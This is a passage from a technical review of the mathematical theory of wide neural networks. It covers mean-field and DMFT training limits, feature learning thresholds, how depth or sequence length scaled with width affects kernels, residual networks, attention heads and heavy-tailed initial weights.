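If $t$ and $N$ grow together at a fixed ratio $t/N$, the result depends on that ratio. Even a very wide network ends up in the second row if training continues for long enough, and the mean-field limit describes it only up to times well below $N$. Stopping early helps because the best test error comes at the end of the first stage. At fixed $P/(ND)$, a larger network starts to overfit later, so there is more time to stop.

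*Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) restates that this separation requires the untrained network to have sufficiently small complexity, and extends the setting to networks that learn the motion of a dynamical system.

### Unlearning with fresh data

Networks can also lose features for a reason that the mean-field equation does predict. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) trained with large batches of fresh samples, so no sample influenced its own later error. At infinite width they obtained the same two equations for $\alpha$ and $a$ as above, but allowed the target function and the activation to differ.

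In numerical solutions, $\alpha$ quickly approaches a curve on which $d\alpha/dt=0$ and then drifts slowly along it. Suppose $\psi(q)=\zeta_1^2q+\zeta_2^2q^2+\dots$ and $\hat\psi(\alpha)=\zeta_1\zeta_1^*\alpha+\zeta_2\zeta_2^*\alpha^2+\dots$, where $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta_k^*$ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation and the target. For small $\alpha$, the curve and the drift along it are

$$a\approx\frac{\zeta_1^*}{\zeta_1\,\alpha},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}\approx-\zeta_2\zeta_2^*\,\alpha^2.$$

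If the second coefficients have opposite signs, $a$ grows like $t^{1/3}$ and the alignment decays like $t^{-1/3}$. If they have the same sign, $a$ shrinks and the alignment improves. Imai and colleagues found that a strong nonlinear term in the data promotes unlearning and that large initial output weights counteract it. They assumed the separation into fast and slow motion based on the numerical solutions, and could justify it rigorously only for small $\alpha$.

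### How many samples does feature learning need?

In the examples so far, gradient descent finds the target direction in a time of order one. For other targets, it succeeds only if $P/D$ exceeds a threshold. Montanari and Wang (2026) calculated this threshold in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* for networks of fixed width in which only the hidden weights are trained.

They distinguish easy from hard directions. A direction is hard if the input's component along it averages to zero for every value of the label, even when the components along the other directions that matter are also given. If $y=z^2$ with $z=w^*\cdot x$, the label does not depend on the sign of $z$, so $w^*$ is hard. If the label is a generic symmetric function of two components $z_1$ and $z_2$, their sum is easy and their difference is hard.

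An earlier paper showed that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns the easy directions within a fixed number of steps at any ratio $P/D$. Montanari and Wang used DMFT to prove that it does not learn hard directions in a fixed number of steps, however large the ratio. The weights still change during these steps, but they partly fit the random details of the training set.

A small alignment of order $1/\sqrt D$ with the hard direction remains, which DMFT treats as zero. It can grow if the loss curves downwards along that direction. For one neuron, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is

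$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P G_i(t)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $G_i$ is the second derivative of sample $i$'s loss with respect to $h_i$. The difficulty is that $G_i$ depends on the same data as $x_i$, because the weights have been trained on them. Montanari and Wang showed that, given the training history, the data matrix is an independent normal matrix plus a correction of low rank. Most eigenvalues therefore follow a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law.

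Above a threshold in $P/D$, a negative eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector has a nonvanishing component along the hard direction. Below the threshold, no such eigenvector exists. If the alignment grows exponentially above the threshold, the search takes time of order $\ln D$, as it did for the single-index targets with $k=2$.

For $y=z^2$ and a single neuron, the predicted threshold rises during the first steps of training:

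| Activation | Threshold at $t=0$ | At $t=10$ | For large $t$ | Observed in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | about 6.0 |
| $9(1-e^{-z^2/9})$ | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | about 3.6 |

The simulations used up to 4,000 input dimensions and 60 runs per setting. The best known algorithms need only $P/D=0.5$, a twelfth of the samples that the GeLU neuron needs. Gradient descent in effect runs a spectral method, which looks for an informative eigenvector, but its sample weights $G_i$ are not optimal. Starting the GeLU neuron from the best spectral estimate instead of at random reduced the number of samples it needed about fivefold.

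The threshold also accounts for grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and generalizes only much later. With 5,000 input dimensions, the GeLU neuron never found the target at $P/D=5$, but found it after about 300 steps at $P/D=10$ and about 100 steps at $P/D=15$. At $P/D=50$ it learned so fast that there was hardly any gap between training and test loss.

The eigenvalue statements are theorems for any fixed $t$, and their large-$t$ versions assume that the DMFT process converges. All of them require activations and losses with bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out the squared loss unless the labels and the activation are bounded. The claim that the eigenvalue transition determines whether gradient descent learns the direction is heuristic, though the simulations support it. For wide networks, the second-derivative matrix is nearly block-diagonal, with one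 block per neuron and an error of order $1/N$ in the smallest eigenvalue. This again requires $P$ and $D$ to go to infinity before $N$.

### A mean-field theory of the trained network

The transition to feature learning also appears in theories that do not track training over time. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks trained with added noise for so long that their weights become samples from a Bayesian posterior. They approximated this posterior by treating the neurons as independent draws from one distribution. Each neuron responds to the average output, which this distribution must reproduce. This static approximation applies at finite width and uses neither the mean-field limit of training nor the response functions of DMFT.

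Below a critical number of samples, the approximate network does not align with the target. Above it, the alignment rises abruptly, as it does in real networks. But for ReLU networks with 512 neurons, trained to compute the parity of a few input coordinates, the approximation greatly underestimated how much the test error fell after the transition. In the real networks, a few neurons aligned strongly with the relevant coordinates, which reduced the errors and weakened the signal for the other neurons.

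A single distribution with the same prior variance for every input coordinate does not capture this effect. When Göring and colleagues added a separate learned variance for each coordinate to the theory, its predictions matched the measured test errors.

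## What happens when depth or sequence length grows with width?

Random errors in the individual layers compound with depth, so the kernels of a plain fully connected network concentrate only if the depth $L$ is small compared with the width $N$. A recurrent network, which applies the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence, departs from its infinite-width limit much sooner, after about $\sqrt N$ steps. Residual networks with suitably scaled layers avoid the problem, because their limit does not depend on how fast depth grows relative to width.

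### How the errors multiply

Consider a deep ReLU network whose weights start as independent normal variables with variance $2/N$. Let $x^\ell$ be the vector of activations in layer $\ell$. For fixed $x^{\ell-1}$, every preactivation is normal with variance $2|x^{\ell-1}|^2/N$, so

$$\frac{|x^\ell|^2}{|x^{\ell-1}|^2}=\frac2N\sum_{n=1}^N\max(0,z_n)^2$$

with independent standard normal $z_n$. Since $\max(0,z)^2$ has mean $1/2$ and its square has mean $3/2$, this factor has mean 1 and variance $\frac4N\big(\frac32-\frac14\big)=\frac5N$. Its distribution does not depend on $x^{\ell-1}$, so the factors of different layers are independent.

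Let $Z$ be the diagonal entry of the last layer's conjugate kernel (CK), divided by its infinite-width value. $Z$ is the product of $L$ such factors, and $\ln Z$ is a sum of $L$ independent terms, each with mean of about $-5/(2N)$ and variance of about $5/N$. By the central limit theorem,

$$\ln Z\;\approx\;\mathcal N\big(-\tfrac12\beta,\;\beta\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{5L}{N}.$$

The average of $Z$ is 1 at every depth, but its median is $e^{-\beta/2}$. At $L=N/10$ the median is 0.78. At $L=N$ it is 0.08, so most networks have a far smaller kernel than the infinite-width theory predicts, and a few have a far larger one.

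The order of the limits matters. If $N$ goes to infinity first, $Z$ tends to 1. If $L$ goes to infinity at fixed $N$, $\ln Z$ drifts to minus infinity, because each term has a negative mean. Neither limit describes a network with a fixed ratio $L/N$.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the log-normal law for a broad class of weight distributions and for layers of unequal width, where $\beta=5\sum_\ell 1/N_\ell$. A single layer of 10 neurons contributes as much variance as ten layers of 100. If the widths grow like $\ell^2$, as Terjék and González-Sánchez recommend, the sum stays bounded at any depth. For linear networks the 5 becomes a 2, matching the variance $2\ell/N$ calculated earlier. Gradients follow the same law, so some networks of a given shape start with gradients that are much too large and others with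 ones that are much too small.

When depth grows in proportion to width, the outputs are no longer a Gaussian process, although they are still normal for a given CK. According to *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021), the output then converges to a mixture of normal distributions whose variance is log-normal. If depth grows more slowly than width, the output converges to a normal variable. With ten layers of 100 neurons, the fourth moment of the output is about 4.9 times its squared variance, compared with 3 for a normal variable.

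### The neural tangent kernel of a deep network

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the analysis to the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a ReLU network with weight variance $2/N$, they proved that its diagonal entries satisfy

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K^{\rm NTK}(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K^{\rm NTK}(x,x)]^2}\;\simeq\;e^{5L/N},$$

where $\simeq$ means equality up to constant factors that do not depend on $L$ or $N$. For a deterministic kernel the ratio would be 1. If $L/N$ stays above zero while both grow, the NTK remains random.

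For depth 10, the formula gives $e^{0.5}=1.65$ at width 100 and $e^{0.05}=1.05$ at width 1,000. If the unknown constant were 1, the standard deviation of the NTK would be 81 percent of its mean at width 100 and 23 percent at width 1,000.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derived an exact limit to replace the unknown constant. The weights of layer $\ell$ contribute $|x^{\ell-1}|^2\,|g^\ell|^2$ to the NTK, where $g^\ell$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's preactivations. This contribution is a product of forward factors from the layers below $\ell$ and backward factors from the layers above it.

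To find the second moment, one multiplies the contributions of two layers, a fraction $u$ of the depth apart. Outside the stretch between them, both contributions contain the same factors, and each squared factor has mean $1+5/N$. Within the stretch, one contribution contains forward factors and the other backward factors, whose product has a mean of only $1+1/N$. With $\nu=L/N$, summing over all pairs of layers gives

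$$2e^{5\nu}\int_0^1(1-u)\,e^{-4\nu u}\,du=\frac{e^{5\nu}}{2\nu}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\nu}}{4\nu}\Big).$$

The excess $1/N$ arises because both passes go through the same active neurons, so a neuron that ReLU switches off contributes to neither factor. Calculations based on the gradient independence assumption often treat the two factors as independent. This is harmless at fixed depth, but when $L$ is proportional to $N$ it would change $e^{-4\nu u}$ to $e^{-5\nu u}$ in the integral, so Seleznova and Kutyniok calculated the dependence explicitly.

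### Order, chaos and the border between them

The result also depends on the variance of the initial weights, which is now $\sigma^2/N$. In a wide network, each layer multiplies the expected squared gradient by $\chi=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\varphi'(h)^2]$, which is $\sigma^2/2$ for ReLU. Gradients vanish with depth in the ordered phase ($\chi<1$) and explode in the chaotic phase ($\chi>1$). The case $\chi=1$ is called the edge of chaos.

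Seleznova and Kutyniok derived the limiting ratio in each phase for ReLU networks with trained biases (constants added to the preactivations). The formula above holds in the chaotic phase, and also in the critical case if the input dimension $D$ is much smaller than $N$. The values below for the critical case are for $D=N$.

| $L/N$ | Example with depth 10 | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic | $e^{5L/N}$ |
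|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $N=1{,}000$ | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | $N=100$ | 1 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | $N=20$ | 1 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 1 | $N=10$ | 1 | 23 | 56 | 148 |

For a critical network of depth 10, the standard deviation of the NTK is thus about 51 percent of its mean at width 100 and about 15 percent at width 1,000. The formulas are limits for large $L$ and $N$, so they are only rough guides for networks as small as those in the last two rows. Seleznova and Kutyniok compared the formulas with simulations at widths 100, 200 and 500, using 500 random initializations for each architecture, and found close agreement for sufficiently deep and wide networks.

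In the ordered phase the kernel concentrates because it is effectively the kernel of a shallow network. The bias of layer $\ell$ contributes $\chi^{L-\ell}$ in expectation, so only about the last $1/(1-\chi)$ layers matter, which is 2 layers at $\sigma^2=1$ and 10 at $\sigma^2=1.8$. Near the border of this phase, where $\chi$ approaches 1, the number of relevant layers becomes comparable to the width, and the variance rises again.

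Without trained biases, the ordered phase would have no advantage. Changing $\sigma$ multiplies the weights' part of a ReLU network's NTK by a constant, so the relative variance of this part is the same in all three phases.

In earlier experiments with ReLU and tanh networks, *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020) found that networks in the ordered phase follow NTK theory but quickly become untrainable as depth increases.

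If the width grows much faster than the depth, the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network concentrates around a deterministic kernel. As the depth increases, this kernel assigns nearly the same similarity to every pair of different inputs, so the fully trained predictor no longer distinguishes between new inputs. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that this collapse is avoidable if the depth and the stopping time grow suitably with the number of samples.

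### The first training step

Deep networks can also leave the lazy regime under NTK scaling. Hanin and Nica calculated how much one gradient step on a single input changes the diagonal NTK entry of a critical ReLU network. The average relative change is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{ND}\,e^{5L/N}.$$

At fixed depth, the average relative change in the kernel vanishes like $1/N$, as in the classical theory. If $L$, $N$ and $D$ all grow in proportion, it stays of order one. Hanin and Nica conjectured that networks with small but nonzero $L/N$ are stable enough to train and can still learn features. Seleznova and Kutyniok showed that, in their setting, the average relative change tends to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase.

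One step on one input is weak evidence about a full training run. Seleznova and Kutyniok also trained networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on handwritten digits, using the adaptive optimizer Adam. The NTK matrix developed blocks of larger entries for pairs of digits from the same class, and it changed noticeably even in the ordered network.

### Convolutional networks

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, tested whether $L/N$ also controls the NTK of convolutional networks. They varied the width $N$, the number of channels, from 16 to 256 and the depth $L$ from 2 to 32 layers. All networks used tanh and learned to distinguish airplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Weight variances of $\sigma^2=1$, 3.44 and 5 placed the networks in the ordered phase, at the critical point and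 in the chaotic phase, respectively.

The variance of the initial NTK, estimated from 1,000 random initializations for each of 16 images, increased with $L/N$ at the critical point and in the chaotic phase, and stayed small in the ordered phase. At the critical point, the curves for different channel counts nearly coincided when plotted against $L/N$. In the chaotic phase they remained separate, unlike those of fully connected networks, so $L/N$ alone does not determine the variance there.

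Matveev and colleagues then trained the networks by gradient descent until the mean squared error reached 0.1 or the run reached 100,000 steps. They measured the kernel's rotation, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the NTK matrices before and after training. The rotation generally grew with $L/N$ in all three cases, including the ordered phase, where the initial kernel hardly varied. In that phase, with 256 channels, greater depth increased the rotation tenfold while the initial variance barely changed. The rank correlation between initial variance and rotation was only 0.45 in the ordered phase.

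A kernel that concentrates at initialization can therefore still change during training. Part of the rotation in ordered networks may occur because they learn slowly, since more steps give the kernel more time to change.

For comparison, Matveev and colleagues trained fully connected networks of width $9N$, which have as many inputs per neuron as a 3 by 3 filter with $N$ channels. At small $L/N$, the convolutional kernels rotated considerably more than the kernels of these networks. At critical and chaotic initialization, they also rotated more than fully connected kernels with the same initial variance. The experiments cover one task and one family of networks and do not establish that a limit at fixed $L/N$ exists.

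### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a hidden state $h_k$ at each step $k$ of a sequence. The simplest version is $h_k=Wh_{k-1}$, with the same $N\times N$ matrix $W$ at every step. At infinite width and a fixed number of steps, the size of the hidden state behaves as if each step had its own independent matrix, so the classical theory gives the same result for a recurrent network as for a deep feedforward one.

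Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, found the sequence length at which they separate. Modern models for long sequences, such as state-space models, are built from linear recurrences and often use complex weights, so the calculation assumes independent complex normal entries of variance $1/N$. Let $Q_k$ be the expected mean square of the entries of $h_k$, starting from $Q_0=1$. The infinite-width prediction is $Q_k=1$ for all $k$. The exact value is

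$$Q_k=\frac{N}{(k+1)(k+2)}\Big[\prod_{j=0}^{k+1}\Big(1+\frac jN\Big)-\prod_{j=0}^{k+1}\Big(1-\frac jN\Big)\Big].$$

The logarithm of the first product is about $\sum_j j/N\approx k^2/(2N)$, and that of the second is about $-k^2/(2N)$. If $k=c\sqrt N$, it follows that

$$Q_k\;\to\;\frac{2}{c^2}\sinh\Big(\frac{c^2}{2}\Big).$$

For $N=10{,}000$, $Q_k$ is 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 10 after 300 and about 180 after 400. With a fresh matrix at each step, $Q_k$ would be exactly 1, and after 400 steps the squared norm of an individual network would vary by only about 20 percent around its mean.

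Sharing one matrix across steps changes the average squared norm because it allows more pairings of the weights. The squared norm of $W^kx$ contains $k$ copies of $W$ and $k$ copies of its complex conjugate, and its average over normal weights is a sum over all ways of pairing them. If each step had its own independent matrix, each copy could pair only with the conjugate from its own step, but with a shared matrix all $k!$ pairings contribute. The additional pairings carry powers of $1/N$, but their number grows quickly with $k$, and their leading contribution of about $k^4/(24N^2)$ becomes of order one when $k$ is comparable to $\sqrt N$.

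Gradients backpropagated through the sequence grow by the same formula. Glorot initialization, the usual weight variance of $1/N$, therefore keeps signals stable only for sequences much shorter than $\sqrt N$. Seleznova proved that real normal weights produce at least as much growth as complex ones. In simulations, signals grew faster in ReLU recurrences than in linear ones, while the corresponding feedforward networks kept their average signal size.

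In feedforward networks with $L$ proportional to $N$, by contrast, the predicted average signal stays correct and only the signal's fluctuations grow. The recurrent result concerns the average size of signals before training. It is still open how the NTK and the training dynamics behave when the sequence length grows with $\sqrt N$.

### Why residual networks can escape

Suppose the layers of a residual network are linear, and the term that each layer adds to its input carries a factor $1/\sqrt L$:

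$$Y_\ell=Y_{\ell-1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}W_\ell Y_{\ell-1},$$

where the entries of $W_\ell$ have variance $1/N$. With $u=Y_{\ell-1}/|Y_{\ell-1}|$, the squared norm changes by the factor

$$\frac{|Y_\ell|^2}{|Y_{\ell-1}|^2}=1+\frac{2}{\sqrt L}\,u\cdot W_\ell u+\frac1L|W_\ell u|^2.$$

The number $u\cdot W_\ell u$ has variance $1/N$, so the factor by which layer $\ell$ multiplies the squared norm has variance of about $4/(LN)$. Over $L$ layers, the logarithm of the squared norm accumulates a variance of $4/N$, regardless of depth. The mean of the squared norm grows by a factor of $(1+1/L)^L$, which tends to $e$ as $L$ increases. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, the variance of the logarithm is 0.04, compared with 2 in a plain linear network.

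The factor $1/\sqrt L$ is essential. If we instead divide the sum $Y_{\ell-1}+W_\ell Y_{\ell-1}$ by $\sqrt2$ to keep its size constant, each layer contributes a variance of $3/(2N)$, and the total is again proportional to $L/N$.

According to *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures* (2020), the NTK of a properly scaled residual network converges to its limit when width and depth grow together. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou and Yang, 2023) proved that, with $1/\sqrt L$ scaling, the CK at initialization has the same limit whether width or depth grows first or faster. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) extended this to more general scaling factors, with errors of order $1/\sqrt N$ in width and $1/L$ in depth, but left the behaviour during training open.

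### Commuting limits during training

Training makes the layers depend on one another, so the proofs for independent layers no longer apply. Zhang and Hayou (October 2026) proved in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* that the limits still commute for the linear network above. They used mean-field scaling, trained only the matrices $W_\ell$, and considered a fixed number of gradient steps. The proof is for one training example and extends to any fixed number.

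The strength of the result depends on whether training uses gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. With clipping, there is a deterministic limit $f_\infty$ after each step such that

$$\Big(\mathbb E\big|f_{N,L}-f_\infty\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}\le C\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\Big),$$

where $C$ depends on the number of steps but not on $N$ or $L$. Without clipping, the output still converges in probability, but its mean square diverges as $L\to\infty$ at every fixed width, already after one step.

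Extremely rare initial weights cause this divergence, and a typical network is unaffected. With a probability of roughly $e^{-L^2/(8N)}$, all $L$ layers amplify the same direction. The first gradient step then makes every layer's matrix exponentially large in $L$, and the squared output is of order $e^{L^2/N}$, which outweighs the small probability.

In experiments, Zhang and Hayou increased width and depth together along five paths, from $L=2N$ to $N=20L$. On a synthetic regression task and on HIGGS, a classification dataset from particle physics, the outputs approached a common value. The error fell like $1/\sqrt N$ with width and, after the first few steps, roughly like $1/L$ with depth, faster than the proof guarantees. Networks with ReLU, tanh and three other activations behaved similarly, but the theorem does not cover them. Layers scaled by $1/L$ instead of $1/\sqrt L$ have different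 dynamics in the infinite-depth limit, and for these Zhang and Hayou cite a 2026 proof by Chaintron and colleagues.

### What the reuse of weights adds

Backpropagation reuses the forward weights, and the response functions in dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) describe the effects of this reuse. Yao and colleagues studied these effects in residual networks with the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling. Before training, replacing the backward weights with an independent copy changes the distribution of each gradient coordinate by at most order $1/N$ in mean square distance, at any depth. Once training starts, as noted earlier, the effect of reuse remains at infinite width if the depth is fixed.

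Yao and colleagues calculated that reuse adds a term to each layer's update that is smaller than the ordinary term by a factor of order $1/L$. They concluded that this added term becomes negligible in very deep networks and proposed limiting equations with independent backward weights. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at width 128, the loss curves with and without reuse nearly coincided even at moderate depth.

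The linear network of Zhang and Hayou contradicts the conclusion about large depth. At infinite width its output starts at zero. With learning rate $\eta$, label $y$ and $q_0=|x|^2/D$, the first step changes it to

$$f=\frac{\eta\,y\,q_0}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^L\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)^{\ell-1}\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)^{L-\ell}\;\to\;e\,\eta\,y\,q_0,$$

which is the limit that Zhang and Hayou proved. The first power is the growth of the forward signal up to layer $\ell$. The second arises because the update of layer $\ell$ contains a gradient that has come back through the later layers and then passes forward through the same matrices. With independent backward weights, the second power would be 1, and the limit would be $(e-1)\,\eta\,y\,q_0$. Reuse thus accounts for 32 percent of the first change in the output at $L=10$ and 37 percent as $L\to\infty$.

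The formula of Yao and colleagues includes only the update of the layer directly below, but the skip connections also carry the same gradient signal into the updates of all earlier layers. Summing over up to $L$ of these updates cancels the additional factor $1/L$. The agreement of the loss curves is not conclusive, because a moderate difference in learning speed is hard to see on the plots' logarithmic axes.

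## Which networks keep a random kernel however wide they are?

As a network widens, its kernel converges to a fixed value if it averages many comparable terms that depend only weakly on one another. The kernel stays random at any width if a few terms make up most of the sum, or if all the terms share a random factor. Random kernels occur in attention layers with few heads, in networks with a narrow layer, and with some heavy-tailed or dependent initial weights. Bayesian networks can also have several equally good mean-field solutions. In most of these cases, the network still has a simple infinite-width description once the random quantity is known.

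### Two ways for an average to stay random

Write a kernel entry as $K=\sum_n p_nX_n$, where $X_n$ is the contribution of neuron $n$ and the shares $p_n$ are positive and add up to 1. If the $X_n$ are independent with variance $v$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(K)=v\sum_{n=1}^Np_n^2 .$$

When all $N$ neurons have equal shares, the variance is $v/N$, which vanishes as the network widens. But if one neuron keeps half of the total, the variance is at least $v/4$ at every width. The inverse of $\sum_n p_n^2$ acts as an effective number of neurons.

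Equal shares are not sufficient if the terms depend on one another. When every pair has correlation $c$, the variance is

$$v\Big(\frac{1-c}{N}+c\Big),$$

which never falls below $cv$. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the network to the accuracy of 100 independent neurons.

These effects occur with $P$, $L$ and $t$ fixed, so they differ from the randomness that builds up when depth grows in proportion to width. They also differ from the proportional regime, where individual kernel entries still converge.

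### Attention with few heads

The input of a transformer is a sequence of tokens, such as words, and each token has a vector $x_i$ of $N$ numbers. An attention head multiplies this vector by three independent random matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, whose entries are of order one. It then computes

$$p_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt N},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{p_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_jA_{ij}v_j .$$

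The score $p_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $y_i$ is a weighted average of the values.

The score is a sum of $N$ terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt N$, so by the central limit theorem it tends to a normal variable instead of a constant. All $N$ coordinates of the output use the same few scores. If $K_{jl}$ is the kernel of the incoming vectors, the kernel of the outputs therefore tends to

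$$\frac{y_i\cdot y_{i'}}{N}\;\to\;\sum_{j,l}A_{ij}A_{i'l}K_{jl},$$

which is random because the weights $A$ are.

Suppose there are two tokens with perpendicular vectors and $K_{11}=K_{22}=1$. The two scores of a token are independent standard normal variables, and its output kernel is $A^2+(1-A)^2$, where $A$ is the weight on the first token. The kernel has mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.13, whether the width is a thousand or a billion.

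Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) proved the general result for a fixed number of heads in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*. In the limit, the scores are normal and independent of the values, and the output is normal conditional on the scores. Because the scores are random, the unconditional distribution of the output is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. The scores become independent of any single coordinate because each coordinate contributes only about $1/\sqrt N$ to them.

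The simulations used four tokens. With two heads, the distance between the actual and predicted output distributions shrank steadily as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. At width 256, the prediction was accurate for one head and for 256 heads. It was also accurate when each head had only 64 dimensions, which is closer to real transformers, where the heads split the width. The theorem covers a single untrained layer.

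### More heads or smaller scores

One way to make the kernel deterministic is to use many heads. A layer with $H$ heads combines $H$ independent copies of this computation, so the variance of the kernel falls as $1/H$. In the two-token example, the standard deviation is 0.045 with 8 heads and 0.013 with 96, as in GPT-3. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, proved that the output becomes a Gaussian process when the number of heads and the dimension of the keys both go to infinity. At width 1,000, the outputs of an untrained layer with one head clearly deviated from a normal distribution, while those of a layer with 100 heads did not.

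The other way, which Yang proposed in 2019, is to divide the scores by $N$. The scores then become deterministic, but they all tend to zero, as Hron and colleagues point out. Every token receives the same weight, so the layer averages the sequence. Starting with equal query and key matrices avoids this, because the score of two tokens then tends to their kernel value.

Even so, Hron and colleagues proved that no fixed attention weights reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer for all inputs, whereas infinitely many heads with random weights can. With random weights, the kernel contains the average of the product $A_{ij}A_{i'l}$, which need not equal the product of the averages. The weights at two positions can therefore be correlated, as they are in a convolution.

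### What training does to the heads

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, extended dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) to transformers in the rich regime. The attention scores can be divided by $N$ or by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the dimension of each head, and in both cases they can change by order one during training. When the scores are divided by $N$, each coordinate of a key moves by order one. When they are divided by $\sqrt N$, each coordinate moves by only about $1/\sqrt N$, but these movements align with the queries and add up.

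With stochastic gradient descent, however, only division by $N$ has a stable limit as $N\to\infty$. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ makes the gradient signals diverge after two or more steps. But when the scores are divided by $N$, all heads start with scores of zero and then follow the same equations, so many heads compute the same thing as one.

Alternatively, the number of heads can grow while $N$ stays fixed. Each head then follows a random path independent of the other heads, and only averages over heads become deterministic. Heads play the same role as neurons in the mean-field limit of a two-layer network.

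| What grows | Scores divided by | Kernel before training | During training by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$, fixed number of heads | $\sqrt N$ | Random | No stable limit |
| $N$, fixed number of heads | $N$ | Deterministic | Deterministic, with identical heads |
| Number of heads, fixed $N$ | $\sqrt N$ or $N$ | Deterministic | Deterministic averages over heads that remain different |

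After 2,500 training steps on CIFAR-5M images, the variance of the attention scores across heads had fallen like $1/N^2$ with division by $N$ but had not fallen at all with division by $\sqrt N$. In vision transformers with four dimensions per head, the squared difference between a network's output and the average output of the widest networks shrank like $1/H$ early in training. Later in training it shrank more slowly as $H$ grew, as in the width experiments on other architectures.

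In practice, transformers are mostly trained with the adaptive optimizer Adam. Bordelon and colleagues derived the right scaling for Adam but no limiting equations. In small language models trained with Adam, enlarging the heads lowered the loss much more with the $\sqrt N$ scaling than with the $N$ scaling. This suggests that keeping the heads different is useful, even though the $\sqrt N$ scaling has no infinite-$N$ limit under gradient descent.

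If $N$ and the depth $L$ both go to infinity in a residual transformer whose layers are scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training. The attention layers then only average uniformly over tokens, although other features change. Scaling by $1/L$ lets the attention layers learn, but the kernel of the untrained network loses much of its structure. Like the earlier DMFT results, these come from a physics derivation and assume a fixed number of training steps.

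### Heavy-tailed weights

Weights drawn from a stable distribution with index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 take extreme values more often than normal weights, because the probability that a weight exceeds $u$ falls only like $u^{-\alpha}$, and their variance is infinite. The Cauchy distribution has $\alpha=1$, and $\alpha=2$ is the normal distribution.

Among $N$ such weights, the largest is of order $N^{1/\alpha}$, and the sum of their squares is of order $N^{2/\alpha}$. The largest weight therefore always makes up a substantial part of the sum of squares, which is the kind of sum that enters the kernels. If $p_n$ is the share of weight $n$ in this sum, then for large $N$

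$$\mathbb E\sum_np_n^2\;\to\;1-\frac\alpha2 .$$

With Cauchy weights this is $1/2$, as if the kernel averaged only two neurons, and the largest share alone is 63 percent on average. Even at $\alpha=1.9$ the effective number of neurons is only about 20 at any width. Neal considered stable weights in the 1990s because they leave some neurons in a wide network important enough to represent individual features, whereas with normal weights each neuron becomes negligible.

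*Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020) and *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) showed that, when the initial weights follow a stable distribution and the activation grows more slowly than linearly, the outputs of a network tend to a stable process instead of a Gaussian process as its width grows. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022) then studied the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a ReLU network with one hidden layer in *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*.

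The output must be divided by $(N\ln N)^{1/\alpha}$. The logarithm appears because each neuron's output is the product of two heavy-tailed numbers, which has a slightly heavier tail than either. With a learning rate of $(\ln N)^{2/\alpha}$, the part of the NTK from the output weights and the part from the hidden weights converge in distribution to two independent random matrices, both following stable distributions with index $\alpha/2$. The limits are independent because the neurons with the largest hidden weights are usually not the ones with the largest output weights.

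A neuron with an extreme activation almost always has a single extreme input weight, so it responds to only one input coordinate. The limit of the conjugate kernel (CK) is therefore a sum, with random coefficients, of at most $2D$ fixed matrices, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each coordinate.

### What is known about training with heavy tails

For linearly independent inputs of length 1, Favaro and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network fits its training data under gradient flow. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error satisfies

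$$\|e(t)\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t}\,\|e(0)\|^2 .$$

The guaranteed rate $\lambda_0$ depends on $\delta$ because the smallest eigenvalue of a random limiting kernel varies with the initialization. Two networks of the same very large width can therefore learn at different speeds.

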